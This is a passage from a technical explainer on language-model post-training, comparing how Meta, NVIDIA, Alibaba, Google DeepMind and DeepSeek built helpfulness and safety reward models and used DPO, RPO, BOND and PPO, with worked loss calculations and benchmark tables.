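Touvron and colleagues reasoned that a single reward model would have to learn both to pick the better answer to a prompt and to distinguish adversarial prompts from ordinary ones, and that these tasks conflict. They trained two models to make each task easier.

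Meta started both reward models from checkpoints of the chat model and replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. This gave the reward models the same knowledge as the chat model. A reward model lacking some of that knowledge might reward invented facts because it could not distinguish them from true ones.

The two models learned from different mixes of data:

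- The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus an equal share sampled from Meta's safety comparisons and the public datasets.
- For the safety model, 90% of the mix was Meta's safety comparisons and a public set of harmlessness comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. The other 10% was helpfulness data, which especially improved accuracy on pairs where both answers were safe.

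Meta made only one pass over the data, since longer training had led to overfitting in earlier experiments.

### The margin and the extra safety loss

InstructGPT's pairwise loss treats every preference alike, whether the annotator thought one answer far better or could barely separate the two. Meta used the strength ratings by subtracting a margin $m$ from the gap between the scores:

$$-\log \sigma\left(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m\right)$$

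Meta tested two sets of margins. The larger set used 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the weakest rating. The smaller set used a third of those values. Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, and the annotator rated it significantly better. Without a margin, the loss is 0.13. With a margin of 3, the loss is 1.31, the same as if there were no margin and the chosen answer scored one point below the rejected one. The lead then has to reach five points before the loss falls to 0.13. The reward model therefore learns to score clearly different answers further apart.

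The margin improved accuracy only slightly. On pairs with a significantly better answer, accuracy rose from 79.1% without a margin to 80.4% with the smaller margins and 80.7% with the larger ones. Average accuracy rose from 62.5% to 63.0% and 62.9%, respectively. The margin also pushed scores toward both extremes, and Touvron and colleagues warned that algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to such changes.

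The safety model was also trained with an extra loss term to distinguish safe from unsafe answers. This raised its average accuracy only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but it raised the share of unsafe answers scoring below 0.5 from 73.0% to 90.4%.

### How accurate the two models were

Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. The table shows how often each reward model gave the higher score to the answer the annotator preferred.

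| Test comparisons | Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Helpfulness | Safety | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |
| Safety | Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |

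Each of Meta's two reward models scored higher than the other on its own kind of comparison. The safety model was 7 points behind on helpfulness, while the helpfulness model was less than 2 points behind on safety. The data mixes may explain this difference, because the helpfulness model was trained on many safety comparisons and the safety model on little helpfulness data. The results show that Meta could not have used its safety model to judge helpfulness. They are weaker evidence that Meta needed two models, since neither was designed to do both jobs.

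Annotators agreed less often when the answers were similar, so part of the drop in reward-model accuracy on such pairs reflects unclear preferences. Touvron and colleagues consider accuracy on clearly different answers most important for improving the chat model.

The safety model's accuracy varied in a similar way, which its average doesn't show. It ranked the answers correctly in 94.3% of pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, but in only 56.9% of pairs where both were safe and 59.9% where both were unsafe. Pairs in which both answers had the same safety label make up 82% of the safety data, so the average mostly reflects accuracy on those pairs.

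Meta also asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to pick the better answer. It agreed with the annotators on 58.6% of the helpfulness comparisons and 58.1% of the safety comparisons. Meta's two specialized models each beat GPT-4 in their own category, but they were trained on comparisons from the same annotators who supplied the test. The accuracy of Meta's reward models was still improving with more data and larger models when Meta stopped.

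### Combining the two scores

PPO needs one reward per answer, so Meta had to combine the two scores. It tagged the prompts that might draw out unsafe answers and applied this rule, where $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ is the helpfulness score:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Meta then converted the result with the logit function, $\ln\left(R_c/(1-R_c)\right)$, which reverses the sigmoid and turns a score between 0 and 1 back into an unbounded number. It rescaled these numbers to keep training stable and to balance them against the KL penalty. Four cases with the same helpfulness score show how the rule works:

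| Safety tag on the prompt | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Combined score | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.12 | −1.99 |
| No | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| No | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Yes | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.39 |

On an untagged prompt, raising the safety score from 0.12 to 0.20 increases the logit by 3.38. Almost all of that increase occurs at the threshold, where the logit jumps from −1.73 to 1.39. The rule therefore strongly rewards the policy for clearing the threshold on untagged prompts, but further gains in safety don't raise the reward. An answer with a safety score of 0.20 gets the same reward as one with 0.95.

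The jump can also be downward. If an answer's helpfulness score is 0.05, raising its safety score from 0.12 to 0.20 lowers the combined score from 0.12 to 0.05. This probably matters little in practice, because such answers are poor anyway.

Tagging matters more. The explanation of Ponzi schemes would earn 0.98 on an untagged prompt and 0.21 on a tagged one. Helpfulness doesn't count on tagged prompts, so a refusal can earn as much as a useful answer that is equally safe.

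On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe (the precision), and 55% of all unsafe answers scored below it (the recall). For every 100 unsafe answers, the threshold missed 45, and it also caught about 7 safe ones. If those 45 were answers to untagged prompts, Meta would reward them for helpfulness alone. A threshold of 0.5 would have caught about 90 of the 100, according to the test of the extra safety loss, but would also have penalized more safe answers.

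These figures come from a test set full of adversarial prompts. About 44% of answers in the safety data as a whole are unsafe, which implies that roughly 5% of safe answers fall below the threshold. If that rate held for ordinary prompts and only 1% of their answers were unsafe, only about 9% of the answers below the threshold would be unsafe. The error rate on ordinary prompts is probably lower, since safe answers to harmless questions should be easier to recognize. Even so, the calculation shows why Meta might choose a low threshold for untagged prompts and rely on tags for the rest.

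### Llama 3 goes back to one model

A year later Meta described a single reward model for Llama 3 that covered different capabilities. Meta kept the pairwise loss but removed the margin, because its benefit had shrunk as the data grew. Meta also trained only on pairs that annotators had rated "significantly better" or "better". This filter removed the comparisons on which Llama 2's reward models had been least accurate. The remaining pairs also varied less in how strongly annotators preferred one response, which is the variation a margin is meant to capture.

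Human annotators still supplied the preferences. For some prompts they also edited the preferred answer or told the model how to improve it, which produced a three-way ranking of edited, chosen and rejected answers. About 82% of the comparisons covered general English, 7% coding, 6% reasoning and tool use, and 5% other languages.

### Nemotron-4 340B scores five attributes

NVIDIA trained its reward model for Nemotron-4 340B on ratings instead of comparisons. The model outputs five scores, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The guidelines for *HelpSteer* (2023), NVIDIA's first dataset of such ratings, define a correct answer as one that contains no mistakes and covers everything the instruction requires. Complexity depends on vocabulary and sentence structure, and an answer has low verbosity if it gets to the point without extra words.

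Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe the data behind the Nemotron-4 reward model. It covers 10,681 prompts, each with two answers that annotators rated from 0 to 4 on all five attributes. The reward model learns to predict these ratings by minimizing the squared error. To get a single score, NVIDIA takes a weighted sum of the attributes. For a smaller reward model trained on the same data, Wang and colleagues used

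$$0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

Suppose two answers both score 3 for helpfulness and 4 for coherence. The first is short and scores 4 for correctness, for a total of 6.95. The second is long and contains an error, so it scores 2 for correctness, for a total of 5.35. Complexity and verbosity have zero weight here, so the second answer's length doesn't directly raise its total.

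NVIDIA argues in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* that this design separates real helpfulness from irrelevant features, such as length, better than pairwise ranking does. Longer answers tend to win more comparisons, but a model that predicts verbosity separately can learn to distinguish it from helpfulness.

Wang and colleagues also point out that adding any amount $f(x)$ to the scores of all answers to prompt $x$ leaves the pairwise loss unchanged, even if $f(x)$ differs from prompt to prompt. An answer that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another. Ratings on a fixed scale don't have this problem. The problem matters whenever a developer compares scores across prompts, as Meta did with its 0.15 threshold. Llama 2's extra safety loss probably helped there, because it taught the reward model to separate safe answers from unsafe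 ones in general, not only within a pair.

NVIDIA's dataset is less than a hundredth the size of Meta's, but NVIDIA put more effort into each example. It used about 1,000 annotators in the United States, hired through the data company Scale AI. At least three of them rated each answer, and two more joined if the first three disagreed strongly. NVIDIA and Scale AI discarded about half of the annotations. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by a statistic that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.47 in the first collection to 0.79 in the final set. Part of that increase came from dropping the answers on which annotators disagreed most, which removes real differences of taste as well as mistakes.

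The Nemotron-4 reward model scored 92.0% on RewardBench, the highest score at the time. RewardBench uses 2,985 prompts to test whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Wang and colleagues also trained Llama 3 70B as a reward model on several datasets. It scored 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2 but only 73.9% when trained on Anthropic's public comparisons, a dataset at least ten times as large. Careful annotation can therefore make up for a much smaller dataset, at least on this test.

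None of the five attributes is safety, yet the Nemotron-4 reward model scored 91.5% on the safety part of RewardBench. Wang and colleagues did not expect this and suggest that people may associate helpful answers with safe ones.

### Qwen2.5's six criteria

Alibaba used one reward model for Qwen2.5 and listed six criteria in its labeling guidelines: truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and freedom from bias. People and automated methods labeled pairs of answers from Qwen checkpoints at different stages of training, and the reward model's data also included the pairs Alibaba had built for DPO. Because the reward model gives a single score, labelers make any trade-off between the criteria, and nobody can adjust it afterward. By contrast, NVIDIA can change a weight, and Meta could have moved its threshold, without collecting new data.

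Alibaba's tests also suggest caution about RewardBench. Alibaba's reward model scored 91.6% on it, almost the same as NVIDIA's 92.0%. On Alibaba's internal test of Chinese preferences, NVIDIA's model scored 50.5%, no better than guessing, while Alibaba's scored 61.3%. NVIDIA's annotators had rated only English prompts, which may explain the result. Alibaba also found that a higher score on reward-model benchmarks did not necessarily produce a better model after reinforcement learning. Developers' reported accuracy figures are therefore an incomplete guide to how useful their reward models are.

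### Larger and averaged reward models in Gemma

*Gemma 2* (2024) describes a reward model about ten times as large as the policy, which would mean about 270 billion parameters for the largest Gemma 2 model. For its largest InstructGPT model, OpenAI had used a reward model smaller than the policy. Google DeepMind trained Gemma 2's reward model on labeled English preference data and focused it more on multi-turn conversations.

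A large reward model takes a lot of compute to run during training, but users never have to run it. Other developers' results suggest that larger reward models work better. Meta's became more accurate as they grew, and NVIDIA's RewardBench score rose from 88.8% to 92.0% when it trained Nemotron-4 340B instead of Llama 3 70B on the same data.

For Gemma 3, Google DeepMind used an improved version of a method called WARM, short for weight-averaged reward models. The developer trains several reward models and averages their parameters. With $M$ models that have parameters $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_M$, the combined model has parameters

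$$\phi_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

Averaging the reward models' weights produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than one of the originals, whereas averaging their scores would require running all of them on every answer. The purpose is to make the rewards more reliable. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, note that reward models often do badly on answers unlike their training data, and list combining several models among the remedies. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says the training data came from human feedback but gives neither the amount of data nor the number of models averaged. Google DeepMind used other rewards for code and mathematics, where a program could check the answer.

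### DeepSeek-R1 uses two models again

DeepSeek trained separate helpfulness and safety reward models for R1, as Meta had for Llama 2, but it collected the judgments and combined the scores differently.

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by DeepSeek-V3. Model judges can favor whichever answer comes first, so DeepSeek had V3 judge each pair four times in random order and averaged the results. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. It also kept the lengths of chosen and rejected answers similar across the dataset so that the reward model would not learn to prefer long answers. NVIDIA addressed this length bias by predicting verbosity separately.

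The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under DeepSeek's guidelines. It judged each answer on its own, without a second answer for comparison. The usual loss for labels like these is

$$-\left[s \log \sigma(r) + (1-s)\log\left(1-\sigma(r)\right)\right]$$

where $r$ is the model's score and $s$ is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. If the model gives an answer a 90% chance of being safe, the loss is 0.11 when the answer is safe and 2.30 when it is not. Scores trained this way have a meaning across prompts, which the pairwise loss doesn't guarantee.

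The helpfulness reward model scores only R1's final answer, to reduce interference with the reasoning before it, while the safety reward model scores both the reasoning and the answer because harmful content could appear in either.

DeepSeek assigned each general prompt to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and only the matching reward model scored the answers, so R1 had no equivalent of Llama 2's override for untagged prompts. In the example above, an answer with a helpfulness score of 0.80 and a safety score of 0.12 would receive 0.12 under Meta's rule but 0.80 under DeepSeek's if the prompt belonged to the helpfulness set. Two developers can both report separate helpfulness and safety models and still reward the same answer very differently.

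DeepSeek used reward models trained on preference comparisons only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final reinforcement learning stage, because longer training against them could lead the policy to exploit their flaws.

### Who supplies the judgments

| Model | Reward models | Source of the judgments | Reported data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Two, for helpfulness and safety | Meta's annotators, plus public datasets | 1,418,091 comparisons by Meta's annotators |
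| Nemotron-4 340B | One, with five attribute scores | About 1,000 annotators | 10,681 prompts with two rated answers each |
| Llama 3 | One | Meta's annotators | Shares by category |
| Gemma 2 | One, about ten times the policy's size | Labeled English preferences | No size given |
| Qwen2.5 | One, with six labeling criteria | People and automated labeling | No size given |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Two, for helpfulness and safety | DeepSeek-V3 for helpfulness; safety labels under DeepSeek's guidelines | 66,000 pairs and 106,000 prompts |
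| Gemma 3 | Several, averaged into one | Human feedback | No size given |

Cost is one reason to use a model as the judge, and Zhong and colleagues also cite evidence that language models' judgments often agree with people's. In 2022, Anthropic used a model to judge harmlessness and people to judge helpfulness. DeepSeek instead used DeepSeek-V3 to judge helpfulness, so R1's reward for a helpful answer reflects V3's judgments.

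When NVIDIA built Nemotron-4 340B, language models were unreliable judges of close comparisons. On RewardBench's hardest chat comparisons, NVIDIA's reward model was right 87% of the time and a language model acting as judge only 54%, so NVIDIA switched to the reward model to rank synthetic answers. DeepSeek partly avoided the problem by discarding close pairs. Meta did the same with human preferences for Llama 3, and NVIDIA dropped answers on which its annotators disagreed too much. These developers agree more on removing unclear judgments than on how many reward models to train or whether people should make the judgments. This filtering gives the reward model less training on close choices, which become more common as the policy improves.

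Developers have since come to rely less on scalar reward models and more on other sources of reward. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the report on Google's proprietary models, describes a focus on rewards that a program can verify and on generative reward models. DeepSeek had stopped using scalar reward models by the time it built V4.

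## Direct preference optimization in repeated rounds

Developers can also train the policy directly on preference pairs, without first training a reward model on them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derived a loss for this, known as DPO. By mid-2024, Meta, NVIDIA and Alibaba were all using it for their largest open models. Most leading recipes no longer include it.

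### From the KL penalty to a loss on pairs

The derivation starts from InstructGPT's objective, which is reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model. For any reward function $r$, the policy that maximizes this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \,\big/\, Z(x)$$

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it too expensive to estimate in practice. Solving for the reward gives

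$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

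Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ is the rejected one. This is the loss OpenAI used for InstructGPT's reward model, with the policy's log-ratios in place of the reward model's scores. DPO training needs only the policy and the frozen reference model, whereas PPO uses four models and has to sample answers during training.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the log-ratio of the chosen answer is +3 and that of the rejected answer is −1. The chosen answer is then about 20 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected answer about 0.37 times as likely. The gap between the log-ratios is 4, and multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 0.4. The sigmoid of 0.4 is 0.60, so the loss is about 0.51, compared with 0.69 before training, when both log-ratios were zero. To bring the loss down to 0.13, the gap would have to reach 20. If both answers are 200 tokens long, this requires raising each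 token's probability by about 5% in the chosen answer and lowering it by about 5% in the rejected one.

Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with more weight on pairs the policy still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

The loss has a weakness that several developers later had to work around. It depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so −2 for the chosen answer and −6 for the rejected one give the same loss, 0.51, as +3 and −1, even though the chosen answer has become less likely in the first case. The loss does not determine which other answers gain the probability that these two lose. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) illustrates this with three possible answers, the third of which the reference model never gives. If the only comparison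 prefers the first answer to the second, a policy that gives the third answer 90% of the time can minimize the DPO loss, as long as it never gives the second. PPO would not produce that policy, because its KL penalty rules out answers that the reference model never gives.

### Why fresh pairs matter

Rafailov and colleagues outlined a procedure in which the reference model generates both answers in each pair and people then label which one they prefer. The researchers expected developers to reuse public datasets where possible. They suggested that if other models had generated the answers in a dataset, developers should first train the reference model on the preferred ones to bring it closer to the data.

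Training also makes the pairs out of date. As the policy changes, it stops giving some of the answers in the dataset and starts making mistakes that no pair covers. To keep the pairs current, the developer works in repeated rounds, each time sampling from the latest model, collecting new judgments and training on them. Meta had collected weekly comparisons for Llama 2 to keep its reward models accurate on the latest model's answers. DPO needs new pairs more directly because the policy learns only from the pairs.

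### Llama 3's six rounds

Meta applied the following cycle six times:

1. Annotators held conversations with several models from the previous round, averaging about four turns. At each turn they compared answers from two different models, which Meta had trained on different data or with different recipes. They rated how much better the preferred answer was and could improve it. Meta made the prompts harder as the models got better.
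2. Meta trained a reward model on all the usable preference data collected so far.
3. The reward model selected answers to the annotators' prompts through rejection sampling.
4. Meta fine-tuned the pretrained model on these answers and other supervised data. The largest models took 8,500 to 9,000 steps.
5. Meta then ran DPO, mainly on the newest preference pairs.
6. At each training stage, Meta averaged the parameters of models from several runs. The best models supplied answers for the next round.

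Step 2 trained the reward model on both old and new comparisons, while step 5 trained the policy mostly on recent ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the recent comparisons as closer to what the policy was producing in that round. The answers still came from earlier models, so the data were only approximately on-policy (sampled from the model in training).

Meta set $\beta$ to 0.1 and excluded formatting tokens, such as those that mark the end of a message, from the loss. These tokens appear in both the preferred and the rejected answer, so the loss would push their probability up and down at once. Meta suspected that this conflict made some models repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly.

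The other change was an extra likelihood term on the chosen answer, the same loss as in supervised fine-tuning, with a weight of 0.2:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(y_c)$$

This term gives the −2 and −6 solution a higher loss than the +3 and −1 solution because it penalizes any fall in the probability of the chosen answer.

Meta also tried PPO but reports that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit. More generally, Meta wanted a simple procedure because it considered complex reinforcement learning less stable and harder to scale. It published no scores for the PPO runs, so outsiders cannot tell how large the difference was or how much effort went into tuning PPO.

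### Llama 2's five versions

A year earlier, Meta had also fine-tuned Llama 2 in rounds. It used only rejection sampling until the fourth of five versions, then added PPO. From then on, each new round of sampling started from the model that PPO had produced.

PPO added considerable work. Touvron and colleagues ran it for 200 to 400 iterations. Each iteration took about 330 seconds for the 70-billion-parameter model, for a total of 18 to 37 hours. Generating answers was at first about 20 times slower than it should have been because of how Meta had split the model across processors. PPO's KL penalty was much weaker than the $\beta$ in Llama 3's DPO, at 0.005 for the two largest models and 0.01 for the others.

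Settings did not carry over from round to round. Meta had to keep readjusting the sampling temperature, for example, because the best value for drawing 10 to 100 samples rose to between 1.2 and 1.3 after reinforcement learning.

Meta used its own reward models to compare candidate models within a round, then had human raters check the major versions. Llama 2 scored higher than ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after its third version, according to the reward models. With GPT-4 as a more neutral judge, the final version had a smaller lead, but its win rate was still above 60%. Human raters judging helpfulness preferred the 70-billion-parameter model on 36% of prompts and ChatGPT on about 32%, with the rest tied. A developer that measures progress across rounds with the same reward model it trains against will therefore tend to overestimate that progress.

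Llama 3 kept the repeated rounds and rejection sampling but replaced PPO with DPO. Its reward model only selected training data and never scored answers during policy updates.

### NVIDIA adds the size of the preference

NVIDIA used DPO once for Nemotron-4 340B, on 160,000 examples, and saw the weakness described above. The probabilities of both answers fell steadily as the gap between them grew, even when the chosen answer was good. With longer training the model overfitted, and improvements on one benchmark usually came with declines on another. Like Meta, NVIDIA added a supervised loss on the chosen answers. It considered this loss especially useful because the reference model had not generated the answers in its pairs. It also used its reward model to keep only examples with a high-quality chosen answer, since the added loss would otherwise teach the policy to imitate poor ones.

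NVIDIA traced part of the problem to DPO's use of a bare ranking. Some rejected answers are nearly as good as the chosen ones, yet DPO keeps pushing the two apart and so unlearns good answers. NVIDIA's next step, Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), sets a target for the gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \mathbb{D}\left[\,\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \;\Big\|\; \eta\left(r^*(x,y_c) - r^*(x,y_r)\right)\right]$$

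The left side is the gap from DPO. The right side is the difference between the reward model's scores $r^*$, scaled by $\eta$, which NVIDIA set to 1. The distance between a policy gap $a$ and a target gap $b$ is

$$\mathbb{D}[a \,\|\, b] = \sigma(b)\log\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma(a)} + \left(1-\sigma(b)\right)\log\frac{1-\sigma(b)}{1-\sigma(a)}$$

In the earlier example the policy's gap was 0.4. If the reward model's scores differ by 0.4, the RPO loss is zero and the pair has no further effect. If they differ by 4, the loss is 0.43 and training widens the gap. If they differ by 0.1, training narrows it. DPO would widen the gap in all three cases. DPO is the limit of RPO as the target gap grows without bound, because $\sigma(b)$ then approaches 1 and only $-\log \sigma(a)$ remains.

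NVIDIA ran three rounds of RPO on 300,000 examples, using the previous checkpoint as both the starting point and the reference model in each round. The policy could therefore move further from its original starting point than it could have with a single fixed reference.

| Benchmark | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | First RPO | Second RPO | Third RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (whole prompts) | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
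| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |

DPO changed these scores very little, and most of the improvement came from the first run of RPO. NVIDIA describes the gains as uniform, and every score did rise from start to finish, but HumanEval fell in the second RPO run and MT-Bench fell in the third. The table doesn't show that RPO is the better loss, because NVIDIA gave it nearly twice as many examples, filtered them less strictly and started it from the DPO model. A fair comparison would have been a second run of DPO on the same 300,000 examples.

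### Alibaba moves from prepared pairs to live ones

Alibaba trained Qwen2 with DPO in two stages, first offline and then online. The offline stage used a dataset prepared in advance. Some of its preference pairs came from annotators' rankings, and others matched a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one, or a program that passed its tests with one that failed. In the online stage, the current policy generated several answers to each prompt, and the answers that a reward model scored highest and lowest became a new pair. This shortens the interval between rounds from weeks to a single batch of training, but it relies on a reward model instead of annotators to judge the answers.

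For Qwen2.5, Alibaba kept the offline stage but limited it to mathematics, coding, logical reasoning and instruction following. Alibaba reasoned that these subjects have correct answers but are hard for a reward model to judge. The supervised model answered new questions, and answers that passed checks became the chosen ones while those that failed became the rejected ones, with some human review. Alibaba then trained for one pass on the resulting set of about 150,000 pairs.

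Alibaba then replaced online DPO with GRPO, which compares each answer with others to the same prompt. The policy generated eight answers per prompt, and GRPO used the reward model's scores for all of them, whereas online DPO would have used only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Alibaba started with the prompts on which the scores varied most, since the policy can learn little from a group of equally good answers.

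So "DPO" in a technical report can refer to quite different kinds of training. Meta used it to teach its models which responses annotators preferred, while Alibaba used it in Qwen2.5 largely to teach correctness.

### Gemma learns to imitate its own best answers

Google DeepMind used a different method for Gemma 1.1, an update to its first Gemma models. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) starts from best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the user sees only the one a reward model picks. This works well but multiplies the computation needed for every reply by N. BOND, short for Best-of-N Distillation, trains the model to produce such answers in a single attempt.

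Let $p(y)$ be the probability that a random answer from the reference model scores no higher than $y$. If identical answers are rare, best-of-N sampling gives answer $y$ with probability

$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y) \approx N\,p(y)^{N-1}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

With eight samples, an answer better than 95% of the others becomes 5.6 times as likely, while a median answer becomes one-sixteenth as likely. This formula has the same form as the optimal policy that DPO starts from, with $\log p(y)$ as the reward and $\beta = 1/(N-1)$, so a larger N acts like a weaker KL penalty. The reward depends only on an answer's rank, so rescaling the reward model's scores changes nothing. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the method harder to exploit than ordinary reinforcement learning.

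BOND minimizes a weighted average of two KL divergences between the policy and this target. One is the loss of supervised fine-tuning on the best of N samples, which is rejection sampling as Meta used it. The other works like reinforcement learning on the policy's own answers. The version used for Gemma 1.1, called J-BOND, repeats these steps:

1. The policy writes one answer to a prompt, and an older version of it, the anchor, writes two.
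2. The better of the anchor's two answers becomes a supervised example.
3. The policy's own answer gets a reward of −2.77 if it scores below both anchor answers, and 0 otherwise.
4. After the update, the anchor's parameters move a small part of the way toward the policy's, for example 2%.

The number −2.77 is $-\log 16$. A median answer loses to both anchor answers a quarter of the time, so its average reward is $-\frac{1}{4}\log 16 = \log 0.5$, or about −0.69, which is the ideal reward for an answer of that rank.

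J-BOND uses a moving anchor instead of rounds. Taking the best of two answers from a model that already imitates best-of-two sampling is equivalent to taking the best of four, and ten such steps are equivalent to taking the best of 1,024. J-BOND needs at most three answers per prompt.

On a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters, J-BOND achieved more reward for a given KL divergence than REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, at each of four penalty strengths. However, a reward model produced the scores, and Sessa and colleagues did not test J-BOND against DPO or PPO, so the experiment doesn't show whether Google DeepMind gained anything by departing from the other developers' choice.

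### Controlled comparisons of DPO and PPO

The original evidence for DPO came from models of up to 6 billion parameters, on sentiment control, summarization and single-turn dialogue. There it equaled or beat PPO. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compares the two on broader tests, with the same base models and exactly the same preference data, capped at 60,908 examples. PPO did better on average:

| Skill | PPO's average difference from DPO, in points |
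|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following, factuality | About the same |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

PPO also improved on the supervised model with some datasets, such as one from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, where DPO did not.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* tested the methods under different conditions from Meta's work on Llama 3, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The paper used fixed datasets, while Meta ran DPO on new pairs from recent models, which removes part of PPO's advantage. Meta also cared about compute when training models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The differences are two or three points in opposite directions, so a developer could reasonably choose either method, depending on which skills it values.

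A comparison like this also doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the data, because PPO learns from answers that the current policy writes and ordinary DPO does not. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that helps separate the two. The paper describes Apertus 1.5, a fully open model family from ETH Zürich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing center CSCS. Xu, Turki and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model in several ways from the same supervised checkpoint and tested it on IFEval and on Multi-IF, which extends IFEval's instructions over several turns.

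| Training after the supervised stage | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with program-checked rewards | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| The same reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Online DPO came close to reinforcement learning, although its judge was a language model that didn't check the constraints with a program. Offline DPO lagged well behind. This suggests that training on the policy's own answers matters more than the choice between DPO and a reinforcement learning algorithm. The comparison doesn't isolate that effect, however, because the offline pairs also came from a different judge and from 24 other models. Meta was choosing between PPO and several rounds of DPO with new human judgments each round, on a model with 405 billion parameters, and no published comparison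 covers that choice.

### Which recipes still use DPO

In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 podcast, Timbers observes that DPO started to disappear from leading recipes with DeepSeek-R1. Developers moved preferences into the reward used for reinforcement learning. The recipe outlines published with the podcast, together with Apertus 1.5, show the pattern:

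| Model | Date | Main steps | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, twice each | Not listed |
| OLMo 3 | Late 2025 | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Specialists, supervised fine-tuning on their answers, reinforcement learning | Not listed |
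| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Supervised fine-tuning, three stages of reinforcement learning | Not listed |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | Specialists, then distillation into one model | Not listed |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | Supervised fine-tuning, two iterations of distillation from specialists | Not listed |
| Apertus 1.5 | October 2026 | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, DPO | Yes |

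A developer may have used DPO even if it isn't listed here, since these are only outlines and a specialist model may have had its own preference training. Lambert only guesses that NVIDIA dropped DPO for Nemotron 3 Ultra, having used it for smaller Nemotron models.

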